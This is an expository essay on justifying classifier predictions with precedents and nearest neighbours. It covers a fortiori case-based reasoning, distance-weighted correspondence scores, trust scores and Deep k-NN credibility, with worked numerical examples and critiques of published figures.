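Lawyers have more developed methods for arguing from conflicting cases. Common-law courts follow stare decisis, the principle that they should decide similar cases similarly. In 2011 the philosopher John Horty formalized this principle in a theory of precedential constraint, which defines when past decisions settle a new case. Van Woerkom's dissertation *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) describes one version of the theory, the result model, as a principle of a fortiori reasoning.

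The theory first assigns each feature of a case to the side it favours. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) uses the example of a company that sues a competitor for misusing a trade secret. The company has a stronger claim if the competitor obtained the secret by deception or bribery, or if the company had taken security measures. The competitor has a stronger defence if the information was available elsewhere, if anyone could work out the secret by examining the product, or if the company had told outsiders.

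Suppose a court found for a company that had taken security measures and been deceived by its competitor, even though the information was available elsewhere and the company had told outsiders. The decision binds any later case that shares both features favouring the company and has no features favouring the competitor beyond the two in the original case. Such a case is at least as strong for the company, so the company must win again.

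In a new case, the competitor bribed an employee, the company had taken security measures but also told outsiders the secret, and the product reveals the secret to anyone who examines it. The precedent doesn't bind this case, because there was no deception and the competitor has a new point in its favour. Its lawyer would use these differences to "distinguish" the precedent. The company's lawyer could reply that bribery is as improper as deception, and that a secret anyone can discover from the product is much like one available elsewhere. The formal theory leaves the court to decide whether to accept these replies.

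Many features are matters of degree, and the theory specifies which direction favours which outcome. A past case G with outcome s binds a new case F if, on every feature, F is at least as favourable to s as G was. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in an article also called *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, illustrate this with judgements about the risk of reoffending, assuming that being younger and having more prior offences both favour "high risk". Earlier assessors judged a 30-year-old with 1 prior offence, a 35-year-old with 5 and a 45-year-old with 4 to be low risk. They judged a 30-year-old with 2 prior offences, a 35-year-old with 7 and a 40-year-old with 3 to be high risk. The table applies the rule to four new people, of whom the 24-year-old and the 45-year-old come from the article.

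| New person | Binding outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age 24, 10 priors | High | Younger than all three high-risk people, with more priors |
| Age 50, 1 prior | Low | Older than all three low-risk people, with no more priors |
| Age 45, 7 priors | Neither | Older than every high-risk person, with more priors than every low-risk person |
| Age 38, 4 priors | Both | Stronger for "high" than the 40-year-old with 3 priors, and for "low" than the 35-year-old with 5 |

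The last result shows that two of the earlier judgements conflict. The 35-year-old with 5 priors was younger and had more priors than the 40-year-old with 3, but received the lower rating. In this theory, a collection is inconsistent if it contains such a pair. Four of the six cases here are free of conflict, so the collection is 67% consistent.

The same analysis applies to the drinkers. Before G was added, k-NN predicted "over" by three votes to two, but no past case was binding for either label. With G in the files, "over" becomes binding. A query can therefore have a majority among its neighbours without a binding precedent, or a binding precedent without a majority.

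### Treating training data as precedents

Prakken and Ratsma apply the theory to the predictions of any two-label classifier. Each row of the training data becomes a decided case, and the correlation between a feature and the label determines which label higher values of the feature favour. The program then generates a two-sided argument about the prediction. One side cites a precedent with the predicted label that has as few relevant differences from the query as possible. The other side points out where the query is weaker than the precedent, or cites a case with the opposite label. The first side replies that the query's stronger features compensate for its weaker ones. If no precedent binds the query, the argument shows what the user would have to accept for the prediction to follow. Prakken and Ratsma stress that this doesn't reveal how the classifier reached its answer.

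When the method was tested on descriptions of edible and poisonous mushrooms, records of telephone customers who did or did not cancel their contracts, and applications to master's programmes, many precedents tied for best, so the choice among them was arbitrary. In *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues reduced the number of ties by choosing the precedents with the fewest weaker features and, among those, the ones with the most exact matches. They acknowledge that this definition of the best precedent is somewhat ad hoc.

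| Dataset | Cases | Consistent cases | Best precedents per query, original definition | Revised definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 82 | 5.6 |
| Telephone customers | 7,032 | 48.4% | 77 | 2.1 |
| Admissions | 500 | 79.8% | 106 | 2.6 |

For trust, the most important result is how often Prakken and Ratsma found binding precedents for other classifiers' correct and incorrect predictions. With a sample of 500 telephone customers, they found one for 76% of the correct predictions and 59% of the incorrect ones. With all 7,032 customers, the figures rose to 97% and 94%. A larger dataset offers more chances of finding a suitable precedent, whether or not the prediction is right. In the full dataset, a user who saw a binding precedent would have learned almost nothing about whether the prediction was correct. The difference was larger for admissions, at 95% and 69%, although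 the 69% is based on few errors.

Conflicts between precedents may be a better warning. The best classifier for the telephone data had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.89 on consistent cases and 0.72 on inconsistent ones. Part of this gap is expected, because a customer who left despite every sign of staying is likely both to conflict with other cases and to be misclassified by any method.

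The amount of conflict also depends on how the program determines which outcome a feature favours. When van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues used logistic regression instead of simple correlations, the consistency of the telephone data rose from 59% (after removing duplicates) to 96%. But the number of "landmark" cases, which no other case with the same label binds, rose from 1,259 to 6,009 out of 7,010, so most cases no longer had a precedent that supported their label.

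Some features have no constant direction. Prakken and Ratsma mention blood pressure, where both low and high values can indicate disease. Van Woerkom and colleagues used data on a fictional benefit for visiting a spouse in hospital. In-patients' spouses had to live near the hospital to qualify, and out-patients' spouses had to live further away. In a simplified version of these data, a precedent for refusal bound every possible applicant, including all those who qualified. When they removed the features without a constant direction from the full dataset and adjusted the rule to match, the data became fully consistent.

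### A court's ruling and a training label

*Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* compares a classifier to a court because both must follow earlier outcomes as closely as possible. Courts have a legal duty to do this, so a judge may have to follow an earlier ruling on a trade secret even after concluding that the first judge weighed the evidence badly. A training label has no such authority. If the breathalyser was faulty when it tested G, there is no reason to treat the next drinker as though the reading had been right. A classifier that followed every past label as closely as possible would copy such mistakes.

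Correct labels can conflict too. Van Woerkom and colleagues examined records of 5,873 people whom US authorities had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The labels recorded whether each person was arrested and jailed for a new offence within two years. Only 8.1% of the cases were consistent, partly because a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences reoffended. Almost everyone else was younger or had a worse record, so her case was binding for "will reoffend" on nearly 5,000 people. A 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences did not reoffend, and his case was binding for the opposite label on about 4,000. These two labels may both be correct because, as van Woerkom and colleagues put it, the process behind reoffending does not respect precedent.

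They then reduced the data to age and prior offences and replaced the real outcomes with the verdicts of a simple rule. The rule predicted reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, and anyone with more than three. The 907 resulting cases were 100% consistent, and six landmark cases were enough to determine all the others. The consistency was guaranteed because, under the rule, being younger or having more priors never lowers a person's rating. The experiment shows that the theory suits labels produced by applying a standard, but it doesn't show that human assessors apply standards so consistently.

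Many labels fall between these two kinds. "Admitted to hospital" records a decision by doctors, and there is some reason to treat similar children alike, but a doctor has no duty to repeat a colleague's unnecessary admission. Even when the labels are court rulings, a program can correctly predict a bad decision. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (2025) notes doubts about both the accuracy of programs that predict judgments and the normative validity of their predictions, meaning whether the law would justify the predicted outcome.

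For a label that records a fact, an a fortiori case supports a more limited conclusion. If more alcohol and less weight never reduce the chance of being over the limit, the query's chance is at least as high as the precedent's was. But the precedent's own chance may have been low. Suppose the files contain 50 people who were heavier than the query and had drunk much less, each with a 10% chance of being over. The probability that at least one was over is 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), so a program searching for an a fortiori case will almost certainly find one. That case will look like a strong precedent, but it implies only that the query's chance is at least 10%. A better estimate requires counting the outcomes of all the comparable people, including the 45 or so who were under the limit.

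## How distance-weighted agreement scores are calculated

A program can count the outcomes of comparable cases, called neighbours, and report the result as an agreement score. The simplest score is the unweighted fraction of neighbours that have the predicted label.

Even a plain fraction of agreeing neighbours depends on which labels the program compares. It can use the neighbours' recorded labels, which show how those cases turned out, or the labels that the classifier predicts for them, as *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) does. Suppose a classifier calls a tumour benign and would also call its five nearest neighbours benign, although all five were malignant. Agreement would be 100% using the predicted labels and 0% using the recorded ones. Predicted labels suit the paper's purpose, which was to check whether a distance groups together cases that the classifier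 treats alike. A score meant to support the prediction needs the recorded labels, because these did not come from the classifier.

The score also depends on the number of neighbours, k. On 12 datasets, Lemaire and Clérot found that agreement tended to fall as k increased, because a wider search takes in more cases from the other side of the decision boundary. Scores calculated with different values of k are therefore not directly comparable. A small k also limits the fraction to a few values. With five neighbours, it can only be a multiple of 20%.

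### Giving nearer neighbours more weight

A plain fraction counts every neighbour equally, whether it is almost identical to the query or barely close enough to be included. *The Distance-Weighted k-Nearest-Neighbor Rule* (Dudani, 1976) proposed giving closer neighbours more weight. The odds of each label can change with distance from the query, so a nearby case is usually a better guide than a remote one.

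Lenz, Bollaert and Cornelis (2023), in *A unified weighting framework for evaluating nearest neighbour classification*, give a general formula that covers most such proposals. For a label c,

score(c) = (total weight of the neighbours labelled c) / (total weight of all k neighbours).

If every neighbour has a weight of 1, this is the plain fraction. Dudani's weight for the i-th nearest neighbour is

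wᵢ = (dₖ − dᵢ) / (dₖ − d₁),

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and dₖ the distance to the furthest of the k. The nearest neighbour has a weight of 1, the furthest has a weight of 0, and the others fall in between in proportion to their distance.

In Dudani's method, which was meant to improve predictions, the label with the most weight wins the vote. Dudani reported that it made fewer errors than unweighted k-NN on an artificial dataset. According to Lenz and colleagues, Bailey and Jain later traced this advantage to Dudani having counted every tied vote as an error. When they broke the ties at random, the two methods performed about equally well. They also proved that no weighting can beat equal weights when the data are unlimited, because all k neighbours are then so close to the query that the nearest is no better a guide than the furthest.

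Macleod, Luk and Titterington (1987), in *A Re-Examination of the Distance-Weighted k-Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule*, replied that real collections are finite. They solved one simple problem exactly and showed that a weighted vote made fewer errors on it. Their version of Dudani's formula gives the furthest neighbour some weight.

Distance weighting usually improves accuracy only slightly. Samworth (2011), in *Optimal weighted nearest neighbour classifiers*, derives the best possible weights for large samples. These weights remove at most just over 8% of the errors that k-NN makes beyond those of the Bayes-optimal classifier, and they reach that maximum when cases have four features. If the Bayes-optimal classifier is wrong 10% of the time and k-NN 12%, the best weights would reduce k-NN's error rate to about 11.8%. On 85 real datasets, Lenz and colleagues found that distance weights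 adapted from Samworth's formula separated the classes significantly better than equal weights.

These results concern predictions, and a weighting that improves predictions need not give a better measure of confidence. *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (Mandelbaum and Weinshall, 2017) tested the weighted share as a confidence score. It measured distances between a network's internal activations and gave a neighbour at distance d the weight e⁻ᵈ. According to a footnote in the paper, counting the matching neighbours or weighting by inverse distance performed comparably. There is therefore little evidence that the exact formula matters much for measuring confidence, although it can considerably change the score a user sees.

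### The correspondence formula

Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, use a weighted share that they call correspondence. Hardware trojans are malicious circuits hidden in the design of a chip. The researchers' programs label each logic gate in a design "trojan" or "benign" from five features, such as the number of logic levels between the gate and the nearest output, and then retrieve the five most similar gates from the training data. A neighbour at distance d has the weight

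1 / (d + 1)²,

and correspondence is the predicted class's share of the total weight.

Adding 1 avoids division by zero when a training case matches the query exactly, and it caps every weight at 1. A neighbour at distance 1 has a quarter of the weight of an exact match, and one at distance 2 has a ninth. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) instead uses 1/(d + ε), where ε is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is tiny, an exact match outweighs all the other neighbours combined.

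Case-Explainer, the software package that Whitten and colleagues used, now cubes d + 1 instead of squaring it, which gives the closest neighbours even more influence. In the paper's example, a program predicts "trojan" for a gate with four trojan neighbours and one benign neighbour. The table shows the weights under each formula.

| Neighbour | Distance | Equal weights | Square | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
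| Trojan | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trojan | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Trojan | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Trojan | 2 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| Benign | 2 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| **Share for "trojan"** | | **80%** | **93.5%** | **97.2%** |

With the square, the trojan neighbours have 1.611 of the total weight of 1.722, or 93.5%. Whitten and colleagues report 94.2%, which neither exponent produces. Elsewhere they describe correspondence as the fraction of neighbours that match the prediction, which would be 80%.

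Other formulas widen the range of scores. Dudani's weights give 100%, because the benign neighbour is one of the two furthest and so has no weight. The formula of Macleod and colleagues gives 85.7%, and Mandelbaum and Weinshall's exponential weights give 93.3%. *DW-KNN* (2025) averages the distances within each class before weighting them, then multiplies the result by a measure of the neighbours' reliability. If all the neighbours are equally reliable and the exponential weights fall at the same rate as Mandelbaum and Weinshall's, "trojan" gets 73.1% of the combined score. This result doesn't depend on the number of neighbours in each class, so four trojans count no more than one trojan at their average distance would.

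### High, medium and low

Case-Explainer labels a correspondence score "high" at 85% or more, "medium" from 70% up to 85%, and "low" below 70%. Whitten and colleagues treat a score below 70% as a sign that someone should review the prediction. Case-Explainer's *Metrics* page describes the bands as examples that depend on the field, and tells users to set their own thresholds by experiment. It also warns that correspondence measures agreement among neighbours, not whether the prediction is correct. But its *CaseExplainer* page describes a high score as "high confidence", which invites users to read the score as a measure of reliability.

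The same cut-offs apply whichever formula produced the score. The *Metrics* page gives an example with four matching neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and one with another label at 0.5. The cube formula gives 86.8%, which is high, and the square formula gives 84.5%, which is medium, but the page lists 94.5%. Similarly, a sample report on Case-Explainer's *Explanation Objects* page lists a score of 94.3%, labelled "high", but its distances give 83.4%, which is medium. Both examples are illustrations, not results from real data, but anyone who used them to learn what a typical score looks like would expect scores that are too high.

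### Dependence on units

Because the formula adds 1 to every distance, the score depends on the units of measurement. Dividing all five distances in the trojan example by ten, as if converting millimetres to centimetres, lowers the squared score from 93.5% to 82.8%, which moves it from high to medium. Multiplying the original distances by ten instead raises the score to 99.8%. Neither change affects the neighbours, their labels or their order.

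When the distances are much smaller than 1, every weight is close to 1 and the score approaches the plain fraction. When they are much larger, the added 1 has little effect except on an exact match, which keeps its weight of 1 while the other weights shrink towards zero. In the example, the exact match is a trojan, so the score approaches 100%.

The drinkers from the earlier example show both effects. With body weight and alcohol scaled to run from 0 to 1, the five nearest neighbours were between 0.071 and 0.200 away, and three of them were over the limit. The squared formula gives "over" a score of 60.0% and the cubed formula gives 60.1%, so distance weighting hardly changes the unweighted score of 60%. Without scaling, the distances ran from 3.16 to 7.07 and the majority was "under", by three to two. The squared formula gives "under" only 48.4%, because the nearest neighbour was over the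 limit and has much more weight than the others.

Case-Explainer recommends scaling the features but lets users turn this off. Scaling doesn't fully solve the problem, because there are several ways to do it. A common method, standardisation, divides each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values are spread. If the features are unrelated, two randomly chosen cases with m standardised features are typically about √(2m) apart, which is roughly 3 for five features and 10 for fifty. The same formula can therefore give all the neighbours almost equal weight on one dataset and depend mostly on the nearest neighbour on another.

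Lenz and colleagues call a similar dependence on absolute scale in exponential weights "arguably undesirable". They remove it by dividing every distance by the distance to the furthest of the k neighbours before calculating the weights. With the squared formula, this gives 89.5% for the trojan example in any units. Units don't affect Dudani's formula either, because it divides one difference between distances by another.

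Mandelbaum and Weinshall found that dividing the distances by a scaling factor, such as the mean distance, made their confidence score worse. If the factor is different for each query, this may be because the division removes useful information. A query whose neighbours are all close looks the same as one whose neighbours are all remote after each is rescaled by its own distances. Standardising the features once for the whole dataset avoids this, though the score still depends on the method of scaling.

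### How a share hides remoteness

Even without any rescaling, dividing by the total weight removes most of the information about how far away the neighbours are. Suppose all five neighbours of a query have the predicted label and are 0.1 away. Each has a squared weight of 0.826, and the total is 4.13. If the five neighbours of another query also have the predicted label but are 50 away, each has a squared weight of 0.00038, and the total is 0.0019. Correspondence is 100% in both cases because the predicted class has all of the weight, even though the second query may be unlike anything in the training data.

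When the neighbours have mixed labels, their remoteness can change the score, but the change is not a useful warning. Adding 100 to every distance in the trojan example lowers correspondence from 93.5% to 80.3%, because a difference of one or two units matters little when all the neighbours are about 100 away. A user who saw 80% could not tell whether the neighbours were remote or the prediction had less support from close ones. The trust score is the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class, so it too can miss remoteness, staying the same if both distances double.

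Lenz and colleagues credit Sarkar with a general version of this point. If a method's class scores must add up to one, they cannot all be low, so they cannot show that a query resembles no stored case. One alternative, fuzzy-rough nearest neighbours, can score each class separately by the query's average similarity to the nearest cases of that class. Similarity reaches zero at a cut-off distance that is the same for every query, so a query far from every stored case gets a low score for every class.

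This method generally did better than k-NN in tests by Lenz and colleagues. But they rescaled its scores to add up to one before measuring performance, so the tests don't show how well it identifies unfamiliar queries.

A simpler remedy is to show the total weight or the distances next to the agreement score. Case-Explainer's sample report lists the distance to each neighbour. The user still needs a reference point, such as the usual distance between neighbours in the training data, because a distance of 0.4 could be typical in one dataset and unusually large in another.

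### Class weights

When one class is rare, even a correct prediction of that class may have few matching neighbours. Whitten and colleagues trained their classifier on 33,961 benign gates and 214 trojans, so trojan neighbours are scarce almost everywhere. Case-Explainer lets users compensate with class weights, which multiply the weight of every neighbour in a class.

In an example on the *Metrics* page, the five neighbours are at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The two nearest belong to the rare class, which is also the predicted class, and the other three belong to the common class, so the plain fraction is 40%. The table shows the cubed score for three settings of the rare class's weight. The documentation sets this weight to 3 in this example and to 5 in another.

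| Weight of the rare class | Correspondence | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4% | Low |
| 3 | 78.1% | Medium |
| 5 | 85.6% | High |

A class weight of 3 triples the ratio of the rare class's total to the common class's total, from 1.19 to 3.58. If the program had predicted the common class, the same weight would have lowered correspondence from 45.6% to 21.9%. If all the neighbours belong to the same class, correspondence is 100% or 0% whatever the class weights are.

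Class weights also change what the score measures. Suppose a user sets the weight of trojans to 159, to match the ratio of benign gates to trojans in the training data. If a gate has one trojan and four benign neighbours, all equally distant, its score for "trojan" is 159/163, or 97.5%. The score is high because trojans are far more common among the gate's neighbours (one in five) than in the training data (about one in 160). That may be a good reason to inspect the gate, but 97.5% is not the share of similar gates that were trojans, which is only 20%.

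### When the scored neighbours also cast the vote

In k-NN, an agreement score is partly circular if it is calculated from the same neighbours that voted on the prediction. In an unweighted vote between two classes, the fraction of neighbours with the winning label is always at least one half. With more classes the minimum is lower, since a label can win with two votes out of five if the other three go to different labels.

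The agreement score may duplicate a probability that the classifier already outputs. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, includes a k-NN classifier with three neighbours, two of which have the predicted label. The classifier outputs a probability of 0.67 for that label, which is the unweighted fraction of neighbours with that label. Displaying the agreement score next to this probability would give users the same information twice, and they might mistake the score for independent confirmation.

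Weighting the score doesn't remove the circularity if the vote uses the same weights, because with two classes the winning label always has at least half of the total weight. If only the score is weighted, it can fall below half. This is why the winning label, "under", scored only 48.4% on the unscaled data on drinkers. The *Metrics* page gives a more extreme example, with three matching neighbours at distances 1, 1.5 and 2 and two others at 0.1 and 0.2. The matching label would win an unweighted vote by three to two, but its cubed score is only 14.5%. Such a score means that the prediction depends on whether the vote is weighted by distance.

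Circularity is even stronger when a program scores a case that is already in its training data. The nearest neighbour is then the case itself, at distance 0 and with the largest possible weight. In the trojan example, removing the neighbour at distance 0 would lower correspondence from 93.5% to 84.6%. A duplicate record of the case would also be at distance 0, so removing only the query itself may not be enough.

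If a different model makes the prediction, there is no minimum. Whitten and colleagues describe both arrangements. In their account of the method, the five neighbours decide by majority vote. In their results section, XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, makes the decision, and the program looks up the neighbours afterwards. Their average correspondence of 96.5% compares two different classifiers only if the second description is correct.

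## The view that neighbour agreement shows when to trust a classifier

When a separate model, such as a neural network, makes the prediction, the neighbours' labels can differ from it, so their agreement can count as evidence for the prediction. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) argued for using this evidence to decide which predictions to rely on. A hospital could show doctors a score that measures the agreement, or send low-scoring predictions to a specialist.

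The usual alternative is the model's own confidence. A neural network calculates a raw score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these numbers is the softmax confidence. It comes from the same computation as the prediction, so if the network has learned something false, the mistake can affect both. Jiang and colleagues write that a classifier "may simply not be the best judge of its own trustworthiness".

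They make two complaints about confidence. One is that it may be poorly calibrated, so that a network is right about only 80% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence. The other is that it may rank predictions wrongly, with mistaken ones above correct ones. Only the ranking matters for choosing which predictions to check. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) showed this in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* by simulating two models that made identical predictions. One model's confidence equalled its true chance of being right, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The other's confidence was the same values compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1, which made it badly overconfident. Confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions equally well in both models because it put the cases in the same order.

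The argument for using neighbours must therefore be that they can improve the ranking. This is plausible because a classifier can discard information about where the training cases are. For example, a logistic regression's confidence rises as a query moves directly away from the decision boundary, even where there are no training cases. The neighbours' labels also come from sources outside the model, such as a breathalyser or a pathologist.

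### How the trust score works

Jiang and colleagues first remove the most isolated cases from each class. For every training case, the program finds the smallest radius around it that contains k cases of the same class (they used k = 10). A large radius means that few cases of that class are similar to it. The program then discards a fraction α of the cases in each class, starting with those with the largest radii. The remaining cases approximate the dense part of the class.

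The program then measures how far the query is from the nearest remaining case of the predicted class and from the nearest remaining case of any other class:

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

The predicted class is the closest one when the score is above 1. If the score is below 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier using the filtered data would have given a different label.

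For the drinker who weighed 80 kg and had drunk 9 units, the nearest person over the limit was 0.071 away on the scaled features, and the nearest under it was 0.112. Without any filtering, the prediction "over" has a trust score of 0.112/0.071, or 1.58. The prediction "under" would have scored 0.63. The other four people don't affect the score, which uses only the closest case on each side.

This makes the filter important. Suppose the files also contain a person who weighed 100 kg and had drunk 2 units, but whom a faulty breathalyser recorded as over the limit. A new drinker weighs 98 kg and has drunk 2 units, and a classifier predicts "under", which is reasonable. The faulty record is only 0.033 away, while the nearest person under the limit is 0.283 away, so the trust score is 0.12, which looks like a strong warning. But the faulty record is far from the other "over" cases. If the filter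 removes it, the nearest remaining "over" case is 0.531 away and the score rises to 1.88.

The filter can't distinguish a faulty record from a rare but genuine one. If the 100 kg drinker really had been over the limit, perhaps because of an illness, the filter would have removed the only precedent for such a person. The researchers' published code also includes a filter that removes cases whose labels differ from their neighbours', but they did not test it in the paper.

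### A query far from every class

The trust score behaves oddly for a query that resembles nothing in the training data. If someone types 800 kg instead of 80 kg, the query is 12.05 from the nearest person over the limit and 11.90 from the nearest person under it, measured on the scaled features. The trust score is then 0.99 for "over" and 1.01 for "under".

Jiang and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from the definition. The two distances can't differ by more than the distance between the two training cases. As the query moves away, both distances grow while their difference stays within that limit, so their ratio tends to 1. A person exactly halfway between the two classes also has a score of 1, but that query is a close call and needs a different response from the distant one, which is a typing error.

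A score of 1 is at least less reassuring than the near-certainty a logistic regression might report for the same typing error. But, as with correspondence, a user can't tell what is wrong unless the program also displays the distances.

### What the theorem establishes

Theorem 4 of Jiang and colleagues connects the trust score to the Bayes-optimal classifier. It assumes that the training cases are independent random draws from one population. The cases of each class must lie mostly on or near a smooth surface, which may have far fewer dimensions than the data has features. The share of scattered noise must be smaller than α. The dense part of each class must also have a reasonably clear edge and not become too thin anywhere.

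The most important assumption is that there is a margin, γ, such that if a query's distance to the dense part of one class is less than 1 − γ times its distance to that of another, the closer class is the more probable label. With γ = 0.2, a query 0.7 away from one class and 1 away from another must be more likely to belong to the closer one.

Given enough data, the theorem then holds with high probability for every query and every classifier at once. The classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier if the trust score is sufficiently below 1, and agrees with it if the score is sufficiently above 1. With γ = 0.2, the cut-offs are 0.8 and 1.25, plus an allowance for errors in locating the dense parts of the classes. The theorem does not cover scores between the cut-offs.

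The allowance can shrink very slowly as training cases are added. Part of it is proportional to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of training cases and d is the number of dimensions of the surface. Halving this part takes 16 times as much data if d is 2, but about a trillion times as much if d is 20. The total number of features doesn't affect this rate, which gives some hope for images, where thousands of pixels may vary in only a few independent ways.

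The theorem depends heavily on the margin assumption. Someone who doubts that closeness indicates the right label would doubt this assumption too, and the theorem gives no way to check it. The assumption is especially doubtful when one class is much more common than the other, because a query slightly closer to the rare class may still be more likely to belong to the common one.

### Why agreement with the best rule can still be wrong

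Even when every assumption holds, the theorem concerns agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which can be wrong. Jiang and colleagues state that the theorem "does not guarantee that the trust score can predict misclassification". They say the score can identify when the classifier is making "an unreasonable decision".

Suppose 1,000 people in a large collection have similar weights and similar alcohol consumption, and 600 of them were over the limit and 400 under. The best rule predicts "over" for all 1,000 and is wrong 40% of the time. Suppose also that these 600 are nearly everyone who was over the limit, while the 400 are thinly scattered compared with the other 9,600 people under the limit, who had drunk much less. If α is one sixteenth, the filter removes 625 of the 10,000 people who were under the limit, and these could include all 400.

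The nearest remaining person under the limit is now far away, so a classifier that predicts "over" gets a high trust score throughout this group. This prediction agrees with the best rule, as the theorem guarantees, but is wrong for 40% of the people. A classifier that predicts "under" would get a low score, although it would be right for those 40%.

The filter makes the problem worse here by removing the evidence of uncertainty. Without the filter, people with both labels would be close to almost every query, and the trust score would often be near 1. A plain count of neighbours would give about 60% agreement, which is the correct probability. Filtering is suited to finding the most probable label, but a user deciding whether to rely on a prediction also needs to know how probable that label is.

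### The experiments of 2018

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the trust score could identify a classifier's errors. They ranked test cases by the trust score and by alternative scores, then measured how often the classifier was right about the highest-ranked cases and wrong about the lowest-ranked. On five small public datasets, with neural networks, logistic regression and random forests, the trust score consistently did better than the classifier's own confidence. It also did better than a similar ratio that compared the closest class with the second closest and ignored the prediction. The comparison with the classifier's prediction therefore provided information beyond whether a query was near a boundary.

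As a neural network was trained for longer on a small dataset of handwritten digits, its accuracy rose and the trust score's advantage over confidence shrank.

The results on larger image datasets were weaker. The networks were 99.1% accurate on handwritten digits (MNIST), 95.5% on photographed house numbers (SVHN) and 93.6% on ten types of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10). On these three datasets, the trust score gave little or no improvement over the networks' own confidence. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 types of object, Jiang and colleagues call the outcome "essentially a negative result".

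The large number of dimensions and classes is a more likely cause of the failure on CIFAR-100 than high accuracy, because the network was only 70.5% accurate and so left plenty of errors to find. Choosing a different α or measuring distances in a different layer did not help. To save time, the researchers skipped the filter on all four image datasets, so these experiments tested a simpler score than the one in the theorem. In some versions, they also compressed the network's activations to 20 numbers.

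In NIPS's published reviews of *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018), one reviewer objected to calling this score "trust". The score can take any positive value, so users can't tell from a score of 1.58 whether to rely on a prediction. Converting scores to percentiles makes them easier to compare, but a score at the 90th percentile doesn't mean the prediction has a 90% chance of being right. The reviewer thought the paper was "onto something interesting" but thought it failed to explain what the ranking was for, or how it improved on or complemented calibration.

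### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, tried to define agreement more precisely. Their method uses the activations in each layer of a neural network to find a separate set of neighbours for that layer. If a network misclassifies a picture of a panda as a bus, the picture's neighbours may be pandas in the early layers and buses in the later ones. Softmax confidence depends only on the final output, so it may not reflect this change.

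For each possible label, the method counts, across all layers, the neighbours that have a different label. Papernot and McDaniel call this count the nonconformity of the label. The method then compares it with the counts for a calibration set of labelled cases that the network did not train on. This comparison comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for judging whether a new case is unusual compared with earlier ones.

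Suppose a network has four layers and the method finds 75 neighbours in each. For a new handwritten digit, 240 of the 300 neighbours have the label "7" and 50 have the label "1". The nonconformity is 60 for "7" and 250 for "1". Suppose also that 90 of the 750 calibration digits have a nonconformity of at least 60 for their correct label. The p-value of "7" is then 90/750, or 12%. If only 3 have a nonconformity of at least 250, the p-value of "1" is 3/750, or 0.4%.

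The method predicts the label with the largest p-value, here "7", and calls that p-value the prediction's credibility. It also reports a "confidence" of 99.6%, which is 1 minus the second-largest p-value. No other label has much support, but the support for "7" is also unusually weak, even though a plain agreement score of 80% would have looked reassuring. The credibility of 12% means that 88% of the calibration digits had stronger support for their correct label.

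Credibility is a p-value, but it is easy to misread as the chance of being right. Papernot and McDaniel encouraged this misreading by checking whether, for example, predictions with 30% credibility were right 30% of the time. There is no reason to expect credibility to match accuracy in this way. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) notes that p-values of this kind are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for typical inputs, so about a tenth of ordinary digits should have a credibility below 10%. If nearly all of those predictions were wrong, the error rate would be close to 10%, but the method was 99.1% accurate on MNIST.

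Credibility is better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Papernot and McDaniel gave their networks images of the wrong kind, such as letters instead of digits, and images rotated by 45 degrees.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Average softmax confidence | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
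| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

The lower averages for credibility are less impressive than they look, because credibility should average around 50% on ordinary images even when the network is working well. Softmax confidence was almost always above 80% on ordinary test images, so it also fell sharply on unfamiliar ones. A fairer test would have measured how well each score separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

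The method also correctly labelled some adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. One attack reduced a network's accuracy on handwritten digits to 0.7%, but the method, using neighbours from all the layers, labelled 94.4% of the images correctly. Against a different attack, it was only 16.8% accurate. Papernot and McDaniel also tested an attack by Sabour and colleagues that alters an image until its activations closely match those of an image from another class. When aimed at the first layer, this attack succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers, although the changes were often large enough for people to notice.

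### What the conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction has a mathematical guarantee, which can make credibility seem more authoritative than other agreement scores. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from the same population are exchangeable.

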